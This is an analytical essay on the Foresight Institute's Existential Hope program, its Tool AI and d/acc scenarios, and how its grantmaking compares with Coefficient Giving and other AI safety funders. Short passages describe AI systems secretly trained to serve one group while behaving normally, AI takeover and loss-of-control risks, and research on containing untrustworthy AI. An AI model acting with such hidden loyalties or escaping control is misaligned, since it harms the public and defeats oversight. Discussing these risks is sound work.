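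In the Tool AI future, people build powerful AI systems that they can control. The systems are often narrow, and they have limited ability to pursue goals on their own. For example, an AI might suggest a thousand possible drugs, while chemists decide which to make and doctors decide which to try on patients. The scenario assumes that such tools could provide many of the benefits people hope for from AGI. It also includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. The dividends could give people an income if AI lowered their wages, a problem that *Gaming the Future* leaves partly unsolved.

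The other future follows d/acc, so many groups develop technology at once and prioritize defenses. Neighborhoods earn money by using their solar panels and batteries to help stabilize the power grid. If the grid fails, they disconnect and run on their own power. Local farms supplement large-scale agriculture, and scientists can build careers through open-source work and prediction markets as well as universities. This future depends on whether decentralized systems can pay for themselves. If they can't, people will choose the cheaper centralized service and discover its weaknesses during an emergency.

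A reader of the Foresight Institute's launch post raised this problem, writing that enough batteries to last for days are still prohibitively expensive and that growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient. The scenario includes the danger that rich communities will buy good backup systems while poor regions remain vulnerable. Such details are useful because people can argue about them more easily than about a flying bicycle.

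According to the Tool AI report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The same reader was surprised, because only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents in a survey he ran on the forum. Erkers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as a temporary path that would let society prepare and keep the option of building AGI later. The survey seemed to be about a permanent ban, so the answers don't necessarily conflict. Neither group was a random sample, and Foresight chose whom to interview.

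The Future of Life Institute interview with Erkers covered combining the tool-based and d/acc pathways, but Foresight's current grants are closer to d/acc. Its 2026 call favors projects in which AI does most of the work and invites research on how large groups of AI agents could monitor each other. Funding these projects makes sense if agents are coming anyway, but it does little to bring about a future that relies on tools.

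Foresight also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to write questions about milestones in each scenario. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* reports that a $5,000 prize for the eight best commenters ended in November 2025, but that people can still forecast until 2030. This is one of the program's better ideas, because if a scenario's milestones keep failing to happen, its supporters will have to explain what went wrong or change the scenario.

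### Why a picture of the future might help

The basic idea is that people are more likely to build something they can picture. Duettmann has said that many projects identify threats to humanity, but very few offer guidance on what to aim for. A young biologist who knows only that engineered pandemics are possible might avoid the subject. One who can picture a world without infectious disease, and sees that it requires better vaccines and air filters, has something specific to work on.

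Foresight also thinks that constant exposure to frightening futures limits the options people consider. Its *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* points out that the best-known references are *1984*, *Black Mirror* and the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that destroys everything to make paperclips. Foresight's *Announcing the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* argues that people remember these because they are simple and powerful, and that hopeful ideas need equally memorable versions.

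Hope could also attract people who dislike talk of risk. Erkers and Skoglund suggest that some technologists turned against effective altruism because they thought it focused too little on the benefits of progress. Someone building a technology that could help or harm might listen to a person who shares their excitement, and then take more interest in building the safe parts first. Persuading them would be especially valuable, since they would otherwise have gone ahead without much thought for the dangers.

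The argument about cooperation is more ambitious. Duettmann wants the program to create common knowledge, meaning that people know about a goal, know that others know about it, and so on. This matters when nobody wants to act alone. Drexler adds that advanced technology could make the gains from cooperation enormous. For example, two countries might be fighting over how to divide $10 trillion. If working together would give them $1,000 trillion, a country that got only 10% would receive $100 trillion, 20 times an even share of the original sum.

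That should make a deal more attractive, but only if the countries care mainly about how much they have. A country that fears its neighbor's army cares about having more than the neighbor does. For that country, a 10% share could be a disaster however large the total. A shared vision doesn't remove this fear, which is why *Gaming the Future* covers defenses and enforceable agreements at such length.

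### The evidence so far

The claim that stories about the future affect politics is modest and reasonably well supported. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyzes how narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do. But this is evidence that frightening stories can be effective too, and it doesn't show that hopeful ones would lead to better decisions.

Blanke and Cascelli (2026) looked more directly at the effects of imagining a better future. For a master's project, they ran workshops in which people explored their feelings about the future, named what they wanted and imagined it together through creative exercises. They found changes in what participants could picture, their relationship to hope and their sense of agency. This fits Foresight's theory, but people who attend such a workshop may be unusually open to it, and those who feel more capable may not act on that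 feeling. The workshops also began with the body and the emotions, which makes them quite unlike an online course about technology.

Fear doesn't always paralyze people, either. Josh Clark, who made a podcast series about the end of the world, told the Future of Life Institute that some people avoided it because they expected it to be depressing. But he came to love humanity more while making it, and the series moved from describing the dangers to explaining what listeners could do about them. One person's experience is limited evidence, but it suggests that giving people a practical way to help may matter as much as a cheerful subject.

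Erkers and Skoglund offer a different kind of evidence, observing that several early thinkers on existential risk, including Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, were transhumanists, who hope technology will greatly improve the human condition. Sandberg has said that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it." But people who spend their time thinking about powerful technologies may notice both the benefits and the dangers, without interest in one causing interest in the other.

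Foresight's own history shows that a vision can attract people without bringing in major funding or leading to working technology. Drexler's vision of molecular machines has drawn people to the institute for forty years, but little federal money followed, and nobody has built the machines.

Foresight's published figures on the program mostly concern its audience. The *Existential Hope* newsletter has over 17,000 subscribers, which is a lot for a small nonprofit. But that number doesn't show how many readers changed careers or started projects, or how many would have done so without the newsletter.

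Foresight could test part of its theory for little money by inviting all its subscribers to apply for the same fellowship. A randomly chosen half would get a message about a world without infectious disease, and the rest would get one about the danger of engineered pandemics. If 1.5% of the first group applied and 1% of the second, or about 128 people and 85, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such tests if the messages were equally effective. The result would apply only to people who already read a newsletter about hope, and Foresight would still have to follow the applicants to learn whether they did anything useful.

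### Objections and replies

Erkers and Skoglund warn that hope could make people complacent, and that people could lose motivation if the promised progress doesn't arrive. They reply that a hopeful approach should add the possible benefits to the discussion without hiding the risks. Foresight's newsletter likewise says that great outcomes "aren't guaranteed". In an episode of Foresight's *Existential Hope Podcast*, the psychologist Clay Routledge distinguished hope from optimism and discussed why hope leads to action. An optimistic student expects to pass the exam, while a hopeful one thinks that studying could make the difference.

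This is a sensible distinction, but an audience may miss it. A meme spreads more easily than a three-hour interview, but it has no room for conditions and doubts and is more likely to leave out the work.

Hope could make things more dangerous by encouraging people to speed up every technology. Erkers and Skoglund consider this a very important objection, and say that any hopeful program has to emphasize differential technology development. Skoglund goes further and thinks most people trying to shape the long-term future should concentrate on existential risk. One reason they give is that it is easier to agree on, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive but people want very different things after that.

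One complaint about utopias is that they reflect their authors. Research including *The Stories We Govern By* shows that visions of AI carry the values of the groups that produce them. The 2023 scenarios fit this pattern. People at a technology institute in San Francisco imagined futures full of clean energy, helpful AI, decentralized networks and space travel, and said little about religion or tradition. The 26 contributors to AI Pathways were more varied, but they still came mostly from technology and research. They included Duettmann and Peterson of Foresight and at least one Foresight grantee, Konrad Kording.

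On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Duettmann described looking for one possible future and then for another that contradicts or complements it. For example, some writers fear that competition will push everyone down to a subsistence income, while Hanson argues that such a life may not be terrible. Duettmann once held a discussion with Hanson, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others to compare these views. *Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018) quotes the entrepreneur Gaia Dempsey, who similarly thinks that worldbuilding encourages many stories that can exist side by side.

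The course and competitions partly achieve this, since anyone aged 16 or over could enter the 2026 contest. But an open invitation mainly reaches people who already know about Foresight and are comfortable in English. When a reader of *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope* asked in 2022 whether the website would be available in other languages, Erkers liked the idea but said the team hadn't considered it.

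Utopian movements also have a terrible record. Erkers and Skoglund quote the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who warns that people who believe they are finally building paradise have been very willing to crush anyone in the way. Foresight has some protection against this because its preferred future has no fixed design. In Drexler and Miller's "Paretotopia", society keeps moving toward changes that help some people and harm nobody, and people can leave a voluntary arrangement that doesn't suit them. But a future without a fixed design is harder to picture, which weakens the case for offering visions at all. Erkers and Skoglund also cite the writer Holden Karnofsky's complaint that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, uniform and alien.

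The objection that visions ignore politics is harder to answer. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who praise AI as humanity's savior and people who call it an existential threat both fail to address the real questions of responsibility. They were not writing about Foresight, but their criticism fairly applies to "Good Singularity", which includes a universal basic income without saying who pays for it or who voted against it.

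Foresight has become better at this. The podcast has covered rebuilding democracy in Poland and Hungary and choosing politicians by lottery. Erkers also recorded an episode with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute on whether incentives and liability could make the Tool AI future happen. Companies can make a lot of money from AI that acts on its own, so someone, probably several governments acting in agreement, would have to persuade or force them to stop at tools.

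## How does Foresight differ from effective-altruist funders?

Coefficient Giving, the main effective-altruist funder, is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, while Foresight's last announced yearly budget was about $3 million. Foresight also funds different subjects, such as AI hardware that people own, brain emulation and nanotechnology, and leaves most alignment and policy research to others.

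Foresight and effective-altruist funders disagree less about the dangers of AI. Both think powerful AI may arrive within a few years and could be catastrophic. Foresight also worries about concentrated power, and effective-altruist funders have begun funding work on that too. The Long-Term Future Fund, another effective-altruist funder, made grants about as small as Foresight's until it closed in the summer of 2026.

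### Budgets and grant sizes

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. At August's rate, it commits the equivalent of Foresight's announced yearly budget about every six hours. One grant of $160 million, for a new alignment organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, was more than a hundred times what Foresight paid to all its grantees in 2024.

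The Long-Term Future Fund was closer to Foresight's size. EA Funds, which ran it, reports that it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Foresight's first ten grants averaged $44,000. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers explains that they had other work they considered more valuable. The unusual grants this manager liked best had also created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the fund. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million.

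The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports many of the same organizations as these funders, but its donors have their own priorities. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, lists 89 grants from the fund in 2025, worth about $35 million.

| Funder | AI safety giving in a year | Size of grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight | About $3 million (announced in late 2025) | Usually $30,000–100,000 |
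| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Usually $200,000–2 million a year for a first governance grant |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Roughly $3 million | $5,000–200,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start with | Usually $10,000–150,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million in 2025 | About $390,000 on average |

Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, including the $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund.

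Small grants alone don't make Foresight unusual. In its call for AI governance work, Coefficient Giving told applicants that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders, which leaves room for Foresight. But the Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and the training organization BlueDot Impact also support small new projects.

Foresight isn't especially fast either. Its applicants wait about three months after the deadline for a decision. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an AI safety institute 12 days after first speaking with its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Coefficient Giving chose that example to show how quickly it can move. A funder with a fixed deadline also has to wait for everyone's proposal before comparing them. Still, waiting is hardest on the independent researchers who suit Foresight best. EA Funds keeps its new fund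 open all year because people who can't get money quickly may take a safe job or start a PhD instead.

### What they pay for

Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, covered six areas: technical tools for governing AI, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law, and research on how AI might develop and go wrong. It excluded work without a major bearing on global catastrophe, such as a study of AI and musicians' royalties. A study of how two countries could verify a limit on training large models might have qualified.

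Coefficient Giving spends more on technical research than Foresight does. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it announced a technical safety call worth about $40 million over five months, for anything from credits for using AI models to the launch of a research organization. Its technical safety giving reached $157 million that year, up from $46 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Foresight excluded general alignment research at the time. The upper end of Foresight's total announced budget was less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety, so Foresight had good reason to fund other areas.

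The Foresight Institute says the areas in its 2026 call are "largely neglected" and that it is "uniquely suited to funding" them. Molecular nanotechnology fits that description well, since Foresight has known the field's researchers for decades. AI insurance does not fit it as well, because an insurer or a law school would have more obvious expertise. Coefficient Giving's governance call also invited work on liability, which overlaps with Foresight's insurance topic.

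The Transformative AI Fund concentrates on technical safety and governance. It will also consider work on "flourishing futures" and on whether digital minds have feelings, but it expects these to be a small minority of its grants.

### How they choose

Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalize marginal returns, so that its next dollar would do about as much good in one area as in another. If another $1 million would do twice as much good in pandemic prevention as in AI policy, it should move money there until the returns are about equal. In the 2026 letter, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the organization has no single theory of how to make AI go well and instead funds a variety of work that looks useful in many possible futures.

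Foresight starts with a view about which technologies would make the future safer, then looks for people to build them. It hasn't published estimates of how much good a dollar does in brain emulation compared with computer security. Such estimates would be very rough, and producing them could use a noticeable part of a $3 million budget. But without them, it is hard to know why Foresight chose these neglected subjects over dozens of others.

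Berger warns funders against thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Foresight has moved somewhat toward this as its calls have become more specific. Specific calls can help when hardly anyone works on a subject, because people learn from them that funding exists. But a funder that asks only for what it has already thought of will miss other good ideas. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications on any relevant subject, partly to find projects that nobody thought to request.

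Coefficient Giving also checks whether applicants have identified the main ways their project could fail or make things worse. None of Foresight's seven published criteria covers this. Its risk criterion is about whether an ambitious project might fail, but a project can succeed and still do damage. Foresight's advisors may well consider such dangers, but asking every applicant to write a paragraph about them would take little effort.

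### Catastrophe and concentrated power

In its 2026 call, Foresight warns of both "civilization-destroying capabilities" and the centralization of computing power, talent and decisions. Effective-altruist funders have emphasized the first danger for years. On its AI page, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*, Coefficient Giving warns of misuse, accidents and loss of control.

Concentrated power became a major subject for effective-altruist funders more recently. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist organization that gives career advice, explains the concern. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but if machines did their jobs, a small group might not need anyone else's help. Somebody could also train AI systems to secretly serve one person or company while behaving normally. If AI companies paid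 most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to look after everyone else.

This risk was neglected in December 2025, when Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on it. Yet 80,000 Hours ranks it as the second most pressing problem, according to Forethought's *Donate*. In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post announcing Hadshar's article, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that the risk seems "equal or greater" than that of an AI takeover and invited people to apply for funding to move into the field.

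Larger grants may follow from Longview Philanthropy's funding round on extreme power concentration, which closed in July 2026. Longview advises wealthy donors and directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Its *New RFP on extreme power concentration* lists twelve priorities, including government use of AI, mass surveillance and AI that follows the law.

Coefficient Giving's announced totals don't list its spending on concentrated power separately. If it spent 1% of the expected $1 billion, that would be about $10 million, more than three times Foresight's entire announced budget. Foresight was early to take this danger seriously, but it can no longer assume that others are ignoring it.

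The funders favor different remedies. Longview's priorities include detecting secret loyalties, company rules against seizing power, and preventing the misuse of autonomous weapons. Foresight wants to give people their own hardware and help groups of people and AIs cooperate without a central authority. People with their own AI could get advice that a government or company hasn't altered. That might help with what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, when people lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together, but it would do little to stop someone who controls an automated army.

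Longview's and Foresight's plans are most similar on computing power. Longview wants to build more of it in democracies, while Foresight wants individuals and communities to own it. Longview's approach could support far more capable models, but a few governments and large companies might still own the hardware.

Hadshar mentions an argument that concentrated power may be the only way to stop an AI takeover. If correct, it would undermine Foresight's whole outlook. She calls the argument "galaxy-brained", meaning too clever to trust, and notes that a dictator might be eccentric or never think carefully about what is good. Duettmann and her co-authors raise the more practical objection that trying to build one dominant AI could provoke rivals to attack first. Neither objection shows that a world with many powerful AIs would be safe.

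Hadshar also advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. Foresight would rather build and test things now. That is usually reasonable with small grants, since Foresight can stop funding an approach that goes badly. Its rule that grantees must release their work is a bigger commitment, because a release is permanent.

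### Open models and government control

Foresight wants more people to run open-weight models on their own machines. Coefficient Giving's governance call invited research on protecting model weights from theft and on compute governance, which means using control over AI chips to influence what people do with AI. None of the call's six areas was specifically about promoting or restricting open models. Compute governance is easiest when nearly all the chips are in a few large data centers that a government can inspect. Foresight's plan would make it harder in principle, though home clusters are too small to train the models that worry governments most.

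Jaan Tallinn's giving shows that these divisions are not strict. According to the funder bulletin, he wants certification for data centers, speed limits on AI, off-switches and controls built into hardware. These policies are very different from giving owners sole control of their computers, yet Tallinn is Foresight's largest identifiable donor for 2026. He may value other parts of its program, since his priorities also include AI that assists human intelligence and AI for healthcare. Data-center rules can also coexist with home computers if the rules apply only to very large installations.

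The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had a main track and two others named Freedom and Fairness, according to a copy of its rules on Granted AI. For all three tracks, evaluators considered every eligible application submitted by the deadline.

### Faster technology

Effective-altruist funders also back technology. Coefficient Giving supported the late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine and has put hundreds of millions of dollars into science. It has separate funds for economic growth in rich and poor countries, and Berger writes that he is glad it is "(finally)" doing more on growth. As an example of what could go well, its AI page links to work by Neil King and Feynman Prize winner David Baker on designing vaccines with AI.

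Foresight differs from effective-altruist funders in how it organizes its work. Coefficient Giving runs growth, science and AI safety as separate programs, so a vaccine project doesn't have to reduce the risk from AI to get funded. Foresight's nodes program combines safety and science, which suits brain emulation but requires reviewers to compare very different projects.

Some effective-altruist researchers are also starting to study the questions behind Existential Hope. Forethought argues that reaching a nearly ideal future may be even more important than avoiding an existential catastrophe. It wants research on "viatopia", a state of the world from which a very good future would be likely. Like Drexler and Miller's Paretotopia, viatopia leaves the final destination open. Forethought works mainly through research papers, while Foresight also uses courses, competitions and memes.

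### Is Foresight techno-optimist?

The label fits to the extent that Foresight expects technology to solve many of the problems that technology creates, but it fits badly if it means leaving AI companies alone. In the 2026 SPRIND interview, Duettmann argued that developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, have obligations closer to those of an airline or a pharmaceutical company than to those of a software vendor.

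She wants evaluations that the developer didn't design, and independent reviewers to try to break the model. She also wants developers to disclose honestly what the training data contained and what the model can do. She says research on understanding models should keep pace with their abilities and not wait for an accident. She considers "high capability paired with low transparency" the riskiest thing to release.

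Coefficient Giving makes a very similar case. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organizations, points out that aviation has accident investigators, medicine has regulators for clinical trials, and finance has independent auditors. AI had little like this until recently. The governance call had already invited work on outside audits and incident reports. Duettmann and Coefficient Giving largely agree on what developers owe the public. She doesn't say whether governments should enforce these duties, while Coefficient Giving pays people to work out what the rules should be.

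In the same interview, Duettmann urged Europe to start its own frontier AI labs. SPRIND has set aside €125 million for this, which could grow toward €1 billion. She thought there might be two or three years left in which a new lab could matter. She hoped for methods that need less data or computing power, or for alignment that people can verify, and was much less interested in a slightly worse copy of an American model.

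New labs would spread power more widely, but they would also add competitors to a race that Foresight's own workshops have treated as dangerous. If a European lab found a much cheaper way to reach today's abilities, others would copy it and go further. Someone whose main worry is losing control of AI could reasonably agree with everything Duettmann says about evaluation and still oppose the new labs. Her support for them is probably the clearest example of how she is more optimistic about technology than many people in AI safety.

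### Shared grantees and applicants

Foresight has funded FAR AI, MATS and the Center for AI Safety, which effective-altruist funders also support. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to what became MATS, $250,000, in 2019, when the program was a student side project. MATS had five fellows in its first group and no permanent full-time staff at the time. It now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety. MATS was no longer neglected when Foresight gave it $70,000 in 2024.

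Foresight also uses much of the same language as effective-altruist funders. Its criteria mention existential risk and short timelines, and it promotes its work on the Effective Altruism Forum. People in the two circles read each other's writing and apply to each other for funding.

The connection became closer in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, the platform with which Foresight may share applications. Most of the fund's applications also went there, with the applicants' consent. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Some evaluators are former managers of the fund, so they may judge applicants who first approached Foresight.

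### Should a small funder look where others don't?

The usual argument for neglected fields is that the best projects get money first, so each extra dollar does less good than the one before. A common simplification is that every doubling of a field's money does the same amount of good. Then

value of an extra dollar = constant × (good done by a doubling ÷ money already in the field)

Suppose alignment gets $350 million a year and a neglected field gets $3.5 million. If doubling either budget would do equal good, an extra dollar would do 100 times as much good in the neglected field. If doubling the neglected field's budget would do only a hundredth as much good as doubling alignment's, an extra dollar would do equal good in both. If it would do only a thousandth as much, the dollar would do ten times as much good in alignment.

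The answer therefore depends on how promising the neglected field is, which nobody knows well. Other funders may have looked at it and had good reasons to stay away, as is likely with human brain emulation, given its enormous cost and distant benefits. The formula also fails when a project needs a minimum amount of money to achieve anything. If a brain map costs $1 billion, doubling its funding from $100,000 to $200,000 achieves almost nothing unless the work is useful by itself or leads someone else to pay for the rest.

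A subject can also be neglected for less sensible reasons, such as falling between two academic fields, needing too little money to interest a large foundation, or sounding strange. Hadshar thinks so few people have tried to prevent AI-enabled concentrations of power that it is hard to tell how solvable the problem is. A few small grants can be a cheap way to find out. Foresight's requests for work on boundaries and insurance seem easier to defend on these grounds than those for work on emulating a human brain, since a year's work on boundaries or insurance could show whether the subject deserves more money.

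Berger's letter supplies some of the best evidence for making small, early grants. Besides MATS, it describes early grants to groups that wanted American cities to allow more housing and later helped win major reforms. But Berger chose these successes for a letter about Coefficient Giving's record. A fair test would also count the early grants that failed, and EA Funds expects most of its new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing.

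Large funders can support work that Foresight can't. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems from doing harm, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Money on that scale can pay for experiments on large models and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. It also lets an organization hire people without worrying about next year's payroll. If alignment is the central problem and researchers have promising ideas, giving the best teams far more money is a sensible plan, even in a crowded field.

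However, good grantmakers may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, argues that dozens of philanthropists want to spend tens of billions of dollars, but very few people can find and check good projects. *Closing the LTFF* puts more weight on noticing important ideas that others underrate. Either way, another $3 million matters much less than what Foresight's staff and advisors can find with it. If they spend $80,000 on an unknown researcher who turns out to be excellent, Coefficient Giving can easily provide the next $2 million.

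An independent funder can also correct other funders' mistakes. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that several capable people will hedge better in separate organizations than in the same office, and that a second funder can step in when the first won't. There may soon be another reason to want independent funders. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* expects much of the new philanthropy to come from the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, with Coefficient Giving as one of the main channels. TNW warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on how much those companies are worth.

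Foresight is too small to make up for a large funder's mistakes, and it isn't completely separate from Coefficient Giving, since Dustin Moskovitz has given to both. But his gift to Foresight was small, and Foresight still chooses its own subjects. A researcher with an idea for a home AI cluster or a molecular machine can apply to Foresight without first persuading Coefficient Giving of its value.
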